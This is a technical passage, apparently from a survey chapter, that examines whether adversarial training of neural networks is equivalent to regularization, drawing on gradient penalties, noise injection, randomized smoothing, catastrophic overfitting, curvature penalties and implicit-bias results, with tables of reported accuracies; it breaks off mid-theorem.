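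Training uses individual noise samples, not their average, and the fluctuations also affect training. In a linear model with a single weight $w$, the gradient of the noisy loss contains the term $2w\xi^2$. The square of a Gaussian variable is skewed and has heavier tails than a Gaussian, so the training steps are skewed and heavy-tailed too. Camuto, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric Heavy Tails and Implicit Bias in Gaussian Noise Injections*, show how such gradient noise can arise in deep networks and argue that it moves training away from the minima of the loss. In their experiments with dense and convolutional networks, training with noise gave worse results than training with the averaged penalty alone. Two methods with the same expected objective can therefore produce different networks.

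### Adding noise inside the penalty

A gradient penalty at the training points has a gap that noise helps to fill. A very flexible function can have zero gradient at every training point and still be steep a short distance away. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011), in *Adding noise to the input of a model*, address this by evaluating the prediction error at the clean input and the gradient penalty at a noisy one:

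$$\big(f(x)-y\big)^2+\lambda\,\|\nabla f(x+\xi)\|_2^2.$$

To second order in the noise, the average of this objective contains the clean gradient penalty plus a penalty proportional to $\lambda\sigma^2\|H\|_F^2$, which discourages curvature without computing the Hessian. Ordinary input noise produces a squared Hessian term only at order $\sigma^4$. The new objective also avoids multiplying the Laplacian by the residual, a product that Rifai and colleagues warn can reward high curvature. However, it introduces a term with third derivatives that can also be negative, so the objective is only approximately a curvature penalty.

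There is also an exact reason to evaluate the gradient at noisy inputs. The Gaussian Poincaré inequality, a classical result, states that

$$\mathrm{Var}_\xi\,f(x+\xi)\le\sigma^2\,\mathbb E_\xi\|\nabla f(x+\xi)\|_2^2.$$

For the ReLU at zero, the variance is $0.34\sigma^2$ and the bound is $0.5\sigma^2$. The gradient at the clean input gives no such guarantee.

Rifai and colleagues compared the methods on handwritten digits, using networks with smooth tanh units. The table shows test error in percent.

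| Training | MNIST | MNIST, black and white | USPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.82 | 2.01 | 5.74 |
| Weight penalty | 1.66 | 2.20 | 5.60 |
| Input noise | 1.33 | 1.70 | 4.85 |
| Gradient penalty | 1.31 | 1.65 | 4.85 |
| Noise and gradient penalty | 1.19 | 1.51 | 4.60 |

Input noise and the gradient penalty gave almost the same error on all three datasets, as expected from Bishop's approximation, and both did better than a penalty on the weights. The networks may still have differed despite their similar error rates. With ReLU units, noise helped less than the gradient penalty, which is at least consistent with the approximation failing at kinks.

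### Random and worst-case perturbations

Even where noise is exactly equivalent to a penalty, the penalty is much weaker than the one an adversary imposes. An $\ell_2$ adversary with radius $\varepsilon$ changes a linear score by up to $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. A random perturbation of the same length typically changes it by only $\varepsilon\|w\|_2/\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions, because a random direction is nearly orthogonal to $w$ when $d$ is large. A CIFAR image has $32\times32\times3=3{,}072$ values, so the adversary can change the score about 55 times as much as random noise typically does.

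The gap in squared loss can be larger still. With $\|w\|_2=1$, a residual of 1 and $\varepsilon=0.5$, an attack raises the loss from 1 to 2.25, while random perturbations of the same length raise it to 1.00008 on average. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, the adversary changes the score by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, whereas moving each coordinate by $\varepsilon$ in a random direction typically changes it by $\varepsilon\|w\|_2$. The ratio of these two changes is $\sqrt d$ if all the weights have the same size and 1 if only one is non-zero.

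Making the noise $\sqrt d$ times longer equalizes the typical change in a linear score, but not the two training objectives. Noise leads to a penalty on the squared gradient, while a small worst-case attack leads to a penalty on the gradient norm itself. They also emphasize different examples. For two-class cross-entropy, Bishop's simplified penalty is equal to

$$\tfrac12\sigma^2\,p(1-p)\,\|\nabla s\|_2^2,$$

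where $s$ is the network's score and $p$ is the probability it gives to one of the classes. The factor $p(1-p)$ is small for any confident prediction, right or wrong. At a margin of $-5$ it is about 0.007. The logistic loss is almost linear there, so harmful and helpful noise nearly cancel. An attack on the same point adds almost its full reduction of the margin to the loss.

### Why randomized smoothing can certify robustness

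Noise can nevertheless guarantee robustness to worst-case attacks if it is large and the model also uses it when making predictions. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. In 2019 Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that if one label has probability at least $p>\tfrac12$ under the noise, no $\ell_2$ perturbation smaller than

$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

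can change the smoothed classifier's answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, the radius is 1.16. On a CIFAR image, the noise itself has a typical length of $0.5\sqrt{3072}\approx27.7$, about 24 times the certified radius.

The noise has to be this long because it must cover every direction, while an attack uses only one. Along the direction of the attack, the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in any number of dimensions. If the attack is not much longer than $\sigma$, the distributions of noisy copies of the original and attacked inputs overlap strongly. The share of votes for each label then cannot change much, however irregular the underlying network is.

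For a linear classifier, the certified radius equals the distance to the decision boundary. For other classifiers, it is a lower bound on the distance over which the smoothed prediction stays the same. The guarantee does not depend on Bishop's approximation, which requires small noise, and it does not apply to the original network when it classifies a single input without noise. Training on noisy inputs makes the network more accurate on the noisy copies used in the majority vote, which raises $p$ and therefore the certified radius.

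## Gradient penalties as the small-perturbation limit of adversarial training

Bishop's expansion averages the loss over small random perturbations. Taking the worst small perturbation instead gives, approximately, a penalty on the norm of the input gradient. This is the closest deep networks come to the exact equivalence between robustness and regularization in linear models. For any fixed network, the approximation becomes exact as the perturbation radius shrinks to zero. But training holds the radius fixed and changes the network, and it can produce a network for which the approximation is poor.

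### The expansion and its error

Write $\ell(x)$ for the loss at input $x$, with the label and parameters fixed. If $\ell$ is twice differentiable, Taylor's theorem gives

$$\ell(x+\delta)=\ell(x)+\nabla\ell(x)\cdot\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top H(z)\,\delta$$

for some $z$ between $x$ and $x+\delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian with respect to the input. The largest value of the linear term over the ball is $\varepsilon\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_*$, by the definition of the dual norm. The last term is at most $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2M$ in size, where $M$ is the largest value of $|u^\top H(z)u|$ over points $z$ in the ball and directions with $\|u\|\le1$. Therefore

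$$\Big|\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\varepsilon\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_*\Big|\le\tfrac12\varepsilon^2M.$$

In the earlier example of $x^2$ at $x=1$ with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the gradient formula's error of 0.01 is exactly what this bound allows.

The curvature $M$ depends on the attack norm. A direction with $\ell_\infty$ norm 1 can have Euclidean length $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions, so $M$ can be up to $d$ times the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian.

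This bound does not apply directly to a ReLU network, because the network has kinks, but a similar one does. The error is at most $\varepsilon$ times the largest change in the gradient within the ball, measured in the dual norm. If no unit switches on or off within the ball, as the operator-norm theorem of Roth and colleagues assumes, the only source of error is the curvature of the loss function itself.

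### From double backpropagation to adversarial training

Drucker and LeCun penalized the input gradient in the early 1990s, long before anyone studied adversarial examples in deep networks. They hoped that making a network less sensitive to its inputs would improve generalization. Training with this penalty requires differentiating the input gradient again, with respect to the weights, so they called the method double backpropagation. The usual form penalizes the squared $\ell_2$ norm of the gradient, whereas the expansion above contains the norm itself.

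The second differentiation was an obstacle for early work on adversarial examples. *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization* (2016) reports that researchers had instead used approximations, such as a separate penalty for each layer, and offers an efficient exact algorithm.

In *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015) derived the penalty from the min-max problem by replacing the loss with its linear approximation and solving the inner maximization for each $\ell_p$ norm. Against an $\ell_\infty$ adversary, the solution is the fast gradient sign method and the penalty is $\varepsilon\|\nabla\ell\|_1$. An $\ell_1$ adversary puts the whole perturbation on the pixel with the largest derivative. In practice, they minimized the loss at the perturbed input, which avoids differentiating the gradient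 but roughly doubles the training time.

They also derived a second-order term for $\ell_2$ attacks, $\tfrac12\varepsilon^2\|\nabla\ell\|_2^2$, and noted that it resembles the effect of Gaussian noise. Their derivation omits the curvature of the network's predicted probabilities, which can contribute more than the term they kept. For logistic regression at a margin of 2, the true second-order term is about 7.4 times as large as theirs.

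Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, connected the penalty to a common variant of adversarial training that averages the clean loss and the loss under attack. To first order, this average equals the clean loss plus $\tfrac\varepsilon2\|\nabla\ell\|_*$. They tested this on CIFAR-10 by training many copies of a six-layer convolutional network, some with gradient penalties and others on single-step or seven-step attacks. At matching strengths, the penalized and single-step networks had almost the same gradient norms, clean accuracy and vulnerability. Training on seven-step attacks gave a similar trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability.

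This is good evidence for the first-order account at small radii. The test attacks changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255. As training went on, gradient norms fell on the training images but rose on test images, so small gradients on the training set did not guarantee small gradients elsewhere.

### How the penalty differs from a weight norm

For logistic loss on a score $f$, the gradient penalty is

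$$\varepsilon\,(1-p)\,\|\nabla f(x)\|_*,$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. It therefore depends on the input, the label and how well the network currently fits them. The earlier one-dimensional network $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ shows how much the penalty can vary while the weights stay the same.

| Input | Score | Slope | Penalty$/\varepsilon$, label +1 | Penalty$/\varepsilon$, label −1 |
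|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 2 | −1 | −2 | 1.46 | 0.54 |

A weight norm would be the same in every row and for both labels. Lyu and colleagues saw this dependence as an advantage, much as Goodfellow and colleagues had for linear models.

A network can reduce the gradient penalty by becoming more confident, without becoming more robust. Consider a linear classifier with $\|w\|_*=7$, a training point with margin 0.5, and $\varepsilon=0.1$. The attack lowers the margin to $-0.2$ and succeeds. Multiplying the weights by 20 changes no decision, and the attack still succeeds, lowering the margin from 10 to $-4$. Even though the score is linear, this scaling reduces the point's clean loss plus gradient penalty from 0.74 to 0.0007 while raising its true worst-case loss, which adversarial training minimizes, from 0.80 to 4.02.

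Small gradients of this kind also cause gradient masking, even in ordinary networks. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with no explicit regularization or adversarial training. Its accuracy was 6.3% under PGD at 4/255 and fell to 0.1% when they aimed the attack at the second most likely class, which made the loss large enough to give useful gradients.

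### Gradient norms and image size

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also proved that first-order vulnerability grows with the number of input pixels in randomly initialized networks. A single unit connected to $d$ pixels shows why. Standard initialization gives each weight a typical size of $1/\sqrt d$, which keeps the unit's output at a stable scale. An $\ell_\infty$ attack changes that output in proportion to the sum of the weights' absolute values, which grows as $d/\sqrt d=\sqrt d$. This factor is about 55 for a CIFAR image and 443 for a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels. The $\ell_2$ norm of the weights is about 1 in both cases, so a ridge penalty would be about the same for both.

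The theorem extends this to fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks of any depth. It assumes independent layers and that half the units are off regardless of the weights, and it doesn't cover residual networks or trained networks. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested trained networks separately. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to up to 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, which adds no information. After training, the $\ell_1$ gradient norm still grew roughly as $\sqrt d$, while clean accuracy did not depend on image size. Stronger adversarial training weakened the growth and eventually removed it, but reduced accuracy somewhat.

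### When the radius is not small enough

The gradient formula can fail completely at an ordinary radius. Suppose the loss is $1-\cos(100x)$ and the training point is $x=0$. The gradient is zero at that point, so the penalty is zero for every $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=8/255\approx0.0314$, however, an attack can raise the loss almost to its maximum of 2, because $100x$ reaches about $3.137$, just short of $\pi$.

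The error bound holds here, but the curvature is 10,000, so the bound is 4.9, which is too large to be useful. The formula can also overestimate the worst-case loss. At $x=\pi/200$ the loss is 1 and the slope is 100, so the formula predicts a worst-case loss of 4.1, although the loss never exceeds 2. For this function, a radius is small only if it is well below 0.01, the distance over which the gradient changes substantially. At $\varepsilon=0.001$, the error is 0.005.

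### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step adversarial training uses the linear approximation to choose its attack. It minimizes the loss only at the point that the fast gradient sign method finds, so a network can make the loss low there and leave it high elsewhere in the ball. For example, if the loss is $1-\cos(200x)$ and the training point is very close to 0, a step of 8/255 covers almost a full period, so the loss is nearly zero at the end of the step but 2 halfway along.

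In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) observed a sudden collapse of this kind in real networks and named it catastrophic overfitting. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with single-step attacks at $\varepsilon=8/255$ and tested it with 50-step PGD from 10 random starts. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Single-step training | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the clean image, step 8/255 | 85.2 | 0.0 |
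| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.1 | 38.9 |
| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.3 | 44.0 |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.8 | 46.1 |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.1 | 0.0 |

Training with seven-step PGD reached 50.7% but took 69 minutes instead of 12. The name "overfitting" is slightly misleading, because the network overfits to the single-step attack rather than to the training images, on which robust accuracy also falls to zero.

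Wong and colleagues suggested that training needs perturbations from the whole ball, but a single step from the clean image reaches only its corners. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tested this by running ten-step PGD and moving each resulting perturbation to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training, so interior points are not necessary.

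They proposed instead that a random start helps because it shortens the perturbation, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. With a random start and a step of 10/255, the average perturbation is about as long as a single 7/255 step from the clean image. Without randomness, the 7/255 step gave 45.4% robust accuracy and the full step gave 36.4%, compared with 45.6% for the random start (all with early stopping). The random start also only raised the largest workable radius from 6/255 to 9/255, and at 10/255 robust accuracy was again zero.

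Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured local linearity by gradient alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the gradient at an input and the gradient at a random point in the ball around it. Around epoch 23 of single-step training, three things happened together on the test set:

- Accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%.
- Accuracy under the single-step attack rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.
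- Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05.

Before that, the average loss under PGD never exceeded the loss under the single-step attack by more than 5%. The linear approximation was therefore good for most of the run and then failed within about an epoch. Gradients are well aligned at random initialization, which explains why single-step training works at first. For a wide one-layer convolutional network, the paper proves that alignment at initialization is at least 0.5, and close to 1 at typical radii.

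The failure also occurs in shallow networks. In a one-layer convolutional network with four filters, one filter became an edge detector that strongly amplifies pixel noise. On clean images its units were mostly off and contributed nothing to the gradient, but a little noise turned nearly half of them on. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Units close to switching on made one of the earlier two-layer networks fragile in much the same way. In deep networks, Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not trace the collapse to particular filters.

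Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty of one minus the gradient alignment to single-step adversarial training. It prevented the collapse at every radius they tried on CIFAR-10, up to 32/255, but training took about three times as long as with the single-step method alone. GradAlign controls the gradient's direction but not its size. If the direction is constant across the ball, a single step finds the true worst case, even if the loss rises much faster than the gradient at the clean input predicts. So GradAlign makes the single-step attack reliable without making the gradient penalty an accurate substitute for the attack.

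Aligning gradients may not be necessary to prevent the collapse. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, found that aligning the logits worked better and halved the training time. They then removed the alignment term and kept only the noise on the image, which still prevented the collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that even plain single-step training never collapsed on ImageNet at radii of 2/255 and 4/255.

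### Penalizing curvature

If the gradient penalty fails because of its error term, one can penalize that term as well. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, started from the observation that adversarial training flattens the loss. When they fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples, the eigenvalues of its input Hessian shrank sharply. Simple attacks were then almost as effective as complex ones. With perturbations of size 4/255, the original network had 38.0% accuracy under a single-step attack and 0.2% under 20-step PGD, while the fine-tuned network had 61.0% and 56.9%.

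Using a quadratic approximation of the loss, they also bounded how far an $\ell_2$ attack must move an input to change its label. If the loss has to rise by $c$, the gradient has length $g$, and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is $\nu$, the distance is at least

$$\frac g\nu\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{g^2}}-1\right).$$

With $g=c=1$, the bound approaches 1 as $\nu$ approaches zero and is 0.5 at $\nu=4$. Unlike the gradient penalty, the bound remains informative when the gradient vanishes, where it becomes $\sqrt{2c/\nu}$. For the loss $1-\cos(100x)$ at $x=0$, the bound guarantees that the loss cannot reach 1 within a distance of 0.0141, and the loss first reaches 1 at 0.0157.

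Computing the whole Hessian would be too expensive, so their penalty, called CURE, measures how much the gradient changes over a short step:

$$\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\|_2^2.$$

Here $z$ is the sign of the gradient, scaled to length 1, and $h$ sets the length of the step. This direction is a good choice because the gradient tends to point in the direction of greatest curvature. The average cosine between the two was 0.90 in adversarially fine-tuned networks. The penalty takes two backward passes, compared with about ten for a strong attack.

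Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, a ResNet-18 fine-tuned with CURE had 36.3% accuracy, compared with 43.7% for adversarial training and zero for normal training. For a WideResNet, CURE reached 41.4% and adversarial training 45.8%. A gradient-free attack on the WideResNet lowered accuracy no further than PGD did, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain the robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that lower curvature is a driving cause of the robustness that adversarial training produces. The results support a large role for curvature, but the gap of 4 to 7 percentage points between CURE and adversarial training may reflect higher-order effects or, as they also suggest, imperfect tuning.

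### Penalizing departures from linearity

Low curvature at the training point or along one direction does not guarantee that the loss stays nearly linear across the whole ball. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured the largest departure directly:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)\big|.$$

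The worst-case loss is then at most $\ell(x)+\varepsilon\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_*+\gamma$, for any radius. For $1-\cos(100x)$ at $x=0$, $\gamma$ is almost 2 and the bound is exact.

Qin and colleagues argued that the worst-case loss is small if the clean loss and $\gamma$ are both small. When the loss is never negative, this follows from moving a distance $\varepsilon$ against the gradient, which gives a loss of at most $\ell(x)-\varepsilon\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_*+\gamma$. This bound cannot be below zero, so $\varepsilon\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_*\le\ell(x)+\gamma$, and the worst-case loss is at most $2(\ell(x)+\gamma)$. This may be why a curvature penalty can work without a separate gradient penalty.

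Their objective adds $\lambda\gamma+\mu|\delta^\star\cdot\nabla\ell(x)|$ to the clean loss, where $\delta^\star$ is the perturbation that violates linearity the most. Finding $\delta^\star$ takes gradient steps within the ball, so training still requires an inner maximization, but of the linearity violation instead of the loss. The search can miss the maximum, so the computed $\gamma$ is a lower bound and the guarantee above does not carry over to the trained network. But the search needs fewer steps than adversarial training, and training on ImageNet was five times as fast.

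The table gives accuracy in percent for a WideResNet with smooth activations on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255. The strongest attack targets every wrong class in turn.

| Training | Clean | Weak attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 85.1 | 56.8 | 48.8 |
| CURE | 84.3 | 48.6 | 45.4 |
| Local linearity | 86.8 | 54.2 | 51.1 |

Local-linearity training did better than adversarial training under the strongest attack but worse under the weak one. This is expected, because a weak attack overstates robustness most where the loss is least linear. Qin and colleagues also found that $\gamma$ was around 10 in networks trained with one or two PGD steps and around 0.1 in those trained with four or more. Adversarial training with enough PGD steps therefore keeps the first-order approximation of the loss fairly accurate.

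Later methods avoid the extra search. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalizes the departure from linearity at the perturbation that adversarial training already uses. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) penalizes an upper bound on the curvature over the entire input space. If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 in the $\ell_2$ norm, this bound is the sum of one curvature constant per layer. This method needs no perturbed inputs, but it restricts the architecture and, like a global Lipschitz penalty, can penalize behaviour far from any data.

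## What the claim that adversarial training is just regularization could mean

Some of the penalties above came close to matching adversarial training, but whether they came close enough depends on what "just regularization" means. It could mean that the adversarial loss is a clean loss plus a penalty, that a penalty could replace the search for harmful inputs, that adversarial training limits a model's complexity, or that the penalty explains everything about the trained network. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for the others.

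### Every robust loss contains a penalty

Let $R_\varepsilon(\theta)$ be the amount by which an attack raises the average loss, so that

$$\text{robust loss}=\text{clean loss}+R_\varepsilon(\theta).$$

The adversary may leave an input unchanged, so $R_\varepsilon$ is never negative. The equation only defines $R_\varepsilon$, so it holds for every model, loss and radius, and no experiment could refute it.

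The same subtraction would turn many other training methods into regularization. Suppose a classifier trains on each photograph or its mirror image, whichever has the higher loss. Its objective is also the clean loss plus a non-negative penalty, but we learn nothing about the method by writing it this way.

The decomposition is informative only if $R_\varepsilon$ has a useful form. For linear regression with absolute errors, it is $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$, which requires no search. For the 0–1 loss, it is $\varepsilon$ times the nonlocal perimeter, which still requires a search but led Bungert and colleagues to a convex relaxation. $R_\varepsilon$ does not have such a form for every model and loss. For deep networks trained with cross-entropy, the forms found so far are approximations, bounds, or identities that hold only under restrictive conditions.

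### Whether a penalty can replace the search

A more practical claim is that some explicit penalty produces networks with the same clean and robust accuracy as adversarial training. Roth and colleagues come closest to this position. They call adversarial training "a form of" regularization in their title, and after training networks on mixtures of the two objectives, they concluded that "the two training methods are equivalent". Their best argument is that the attack and the penalty are computed in almost the same way, since PGD on a locally linear network behaves like the power method.

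However, the power method is a search, so the result does not suggest that training can work without a search. Roth and colleagues expect a plain input-gradient penalty to fall short. The gradient corresponds to a single step of the power method, which is usually not enough to find the worst direction.

A fair test would train penalized and adversarially trained networks on the same data with the same architecture, and vary the strength of the penalty. Networks can usually gain robust accuracy by giving up clean accuracy, so the test should compare the whole trade-off rather than a single point on it. It also needs strong attacks, because a penalty on gradients can cause gradient masking. If the penalized networks matched the adversarially trained ones throughout, that would confirm the claim for the architectures and radii tested. A persistent gap would refute the claim only for the penalty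 tested, since another penalty might do better, but repeated failures of well-tuned penalties would make the general claim less plausible.

### Limiting complexity or specifying behaviour

Weight decay is meant to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its training set. It should narrow the gap between training and test performance and matter less as the dataset grows.

There is a good argument that adversarial training does something similar. A flexible model can fit two training examples that are 0.1 apart and have opposite labels, but it cannot classify both correctly under perturbations of 0.05, as with the paired examples earlier. Requiring robustness therefore rules out many ways of fitting the data. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (2022) applies this reasoning to random labels and argues that memorizing them under attack takes a "much more complicated decision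 boundary".

But the functions that remain need not be simple. In the earlier example of three two-layer networks, the most robust had a squared weight norm of 204, compared with 2.8 for the least robust. Robust performance can also be harder to generalize from training to test data. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) discusses a bound on the gap between training and test loss for linear classifiers with a limited $\ell_2$ norm. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the bound has an extra term proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt{d/m}$, for $d$ input features and $m$ examples. Limiting the $\ell_1$ norm instead removes the factor $\sqrt d$. Adversarial training may therefore need a separate regularizer that suits the attack.

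The effect of more data is the sharper test. In a variant of the one-dimensional example, class 0 fills $[-1,0]$ and class 1 fills $[0,1]$, except that inputs in $(0.5,0.52)$, 1% of the data, truly belong to class 0. The perturbation radius is 0.1.

| Classifier | Clean risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Labels the small interval correctly | 0 | 0.21 |
| Ignores the small interval | 0.01 | 0.11 |

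Adversarial training selects the classifier that ignores the interval, even with unlimited data. If a complexity penalty still reduced accuracy with that much data, it would be a sign that the coefficient was too large. But here the loss of accuracy is correct if the goal is a classifier that withstands perturbations of 0.1.

Adversarial training can be treated as a specification of the desired behaviour. Bungert and colleagues prove an equivalence with regularization, but they describe the min-max problem as a way "to explicitly enforce robustness" and call the effect of explicit regularization on robustness "less direct". A user typically chooses a weight-decay coefficient for its effect on held-out accuracy, whereas the radius is supposed to reflect what an attacker can do. The two views are compatible in small samples, where a requirement that the user imposes for security may also reduce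 overfitting, but they diverge when data are plentiful.

"Regularization" has another meaning in the study of inverse problems, such as reconstructing an image from noisy measurements. There it means a family of stable reconstruction methods that approach the correct solution as the noise vanishes. *Explainable Learning Based Regularization of Inverse Problems* (2025) proves that adversarial training of one class of reconstruction methods produces a regularization in this sense. The attack radius goes to zero in this result, so it does not apply to an attacker with a fixed radius.

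### Whether the penalty explains the trained network

The strongest version of the claim is that the penalty fully explains the network that adversarial training produces. Matching accuracy would not establish this, because two networks can be equally accurate while making different mistakes or relying on different features of the input. To test the claim, researchers can compare these properties in adversarially trained networks and networks trained with the penalty, at equal accuracy. A reproducible difference larger than that between two runs of the same method would refute the claim for that penalty.

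The main rival explanation is that adversarial training changes which features a network learns. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues distinguished robust features from non-robust ones. Non-robust features predict the label on ordinary data, but a small perturbation can reverse them, so using them no longer lowers the training loss under adversarial training. This could explain effects that seem to have little to do with smoothness, such as how useful the network's features are for other tasks.

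Regularization can also change which features a model uses, so such a change is not in itself evidence against it. Suppose one input feature of a linear classifier is always $0.05$ for one class and $-0.05$ for the other, and an $\ell_\infty$ attack has radius $0.1$. A weight $w_j$ on this feature adds at most $0.05|w_j|$ to each margin, while the attack takes away $0.1|w_j|$. Adversarial training therefore sets the weight to zero. The classifier has "learned robust features" because of the penalty $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$. For a deep network, a change in features is evidence against regularization only if the penalty does not produce the same change.

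### The same objective can produce different models

Even if the two objectives were exactly equal, training on them could produce different networks. The loss of a neural network is non-convex in its weights and may have many minima, and the one that training reaches may depend on the optimizer, the step size and the starting point.

The optimizer can matter even for linear models. If a linear classifier can separate the data under attack, scaling up its weights keeps lowering the worst-case logistic loss towards zero. The loss then has no minimum, and many directions of $w$ bring it arbitrarily close to zero. Li, Fang and colleagues proved in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent Based Adversarial Training on Separable Data* that gradient descent with very small steps picks the direction with the largest margin under attack, relative to $\|w\|_2$. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*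 extends this to any constant step size. Tsilivis and colleagues proved a corresponding result for other optimizers with infinitely small steps, where each optimizer's own norm replaces $\|w\|_2$. For coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient, this is the $\ell_1$ norm.

A single training point shows the difference. Let $x=(2,1)$ with label $+1$, and let the $\ell_\infty$ training radius be 0.5.

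| Training | Final direction of $w$ | $\ell_\infty$ distance to boundary | $\ell_2$ distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, gradient descent | (2, 1) | 1.67 | 2.24 |
| Adversarial, gradient descent | (3, 1) | 1.75 | 2.21 |
| Adversarial, coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Training drives the same objective to zero for both adversarially trained classifiers, but they differ in robustness. The difference disappears at a radius of 1, where gradient descent also stops using the second coordinate.

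This is still regularization in the sense that, as Li and colleagues observed, the robust solution found by gradient descent also minimizes a mixture of two norms subject to fitting the clean data. Here the mixture is $\|w\|_2+0.32\|w\|_1$, subject to a clean margin of at least 1. The $\ell_2$ norm comes from gradient descent and the $\ell_1$ norm from the attack. With coordinate descent, both norms are $\ell_1$. The equivalent penalty therefore depends on the optimizer as well as the attack, so it cannot be determined from the adversarial objective alone.

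Changing the parameterization can have the same effect. Tsilivis and colleagues replaced each weight $w_j$ with $u_j^2-v_j^2$, which leaves the set of possible classifiers unchanged. Gradient descent on $u$ and $v$ is then biased towards a small $\ell_1$ norm in $w$. In one simulation with few training examples, the gap between robust accuracy on the training and test sets varied by more than 20 percentage points across methods that performed about equally well without an attack.

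They found a smaller effect in neural networks. On handwritten 2s and 7s with an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.2, they trained two-layer ReLU networks with gradient descent and with sign descent, which uses only the signs of the gradient. Both reached 100% robust training accuracy, but sign descent's robust test accuracy was 4.11 percentage points higher, averaged over three runs. With convolutional networks on all ten digits, gradient descent did better. The comparison isolates the effect of the optimizer fairly well, but three runs is a small sample.

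Objectives that share a minimizer can also lead training along different paths. For Gaussian data and squared error, the formula in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* has the gradient

$$\Big(1+\varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\tfrac{\|w\|_2}{\sqrt{2\mathcal R}}\Big)\nabla\mathcal R+\Big(\varepsilon\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\tfrac{\sqrt{2\mathcal R}}{\|w\|_2}+\varepsilon^2\Big)w.$$

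This is the gradient of a ridge objective, $\mathcal R+\tfrac\lambda2\|w\|_2^2$, with a learning rate and a $\lambda$ that change during training. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\|w\|_2=1$, as the clean risk falls from 0.5 to 0.005, the effective $\lambda$ falls from 0.083 to 0.010 and the learning rate rises from 1.08 to 1.80 times its nominal value. Ridge regression with the right fixed $\lambda$ takes a different path to the same minimum. In a non-convex problem, a different path could lead to a different minimum.

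PGD adds another difference because it can miss the worst perturbation. The update then reduces the loss at a less harmful input, an error that a penalty computed from a formula would avoid. The algorithms people run can therefore differ even when the two objectives are identical.

### Lyu and Zhu's theorem for deep networks

In *Implicit Bias of Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Lyu and Zhu work out what adversarial training without an explicit penalty favours in homogeneous deep networks. In these networks, multiplying all the parameters by $a>0$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $a$. Fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without biases have this property. Scaling the parameters changes the size of the input gradient but not its direction, so attacks such as the fast gradient sign method produce the same perturbation.

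As Tsilivis and colleagues state the theorem, it assumes infinitely small training steps, perturbations that do not depend on the scale of the parameters, and a worst-case exponential loss that goes to zero. The direction of the parameters then converges to that of a stationary point of

$$\min_\theta\tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2\quad\text{such that}\quad\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}y_i f(x_i+\delta)\ge1\text{ for all }i.$$

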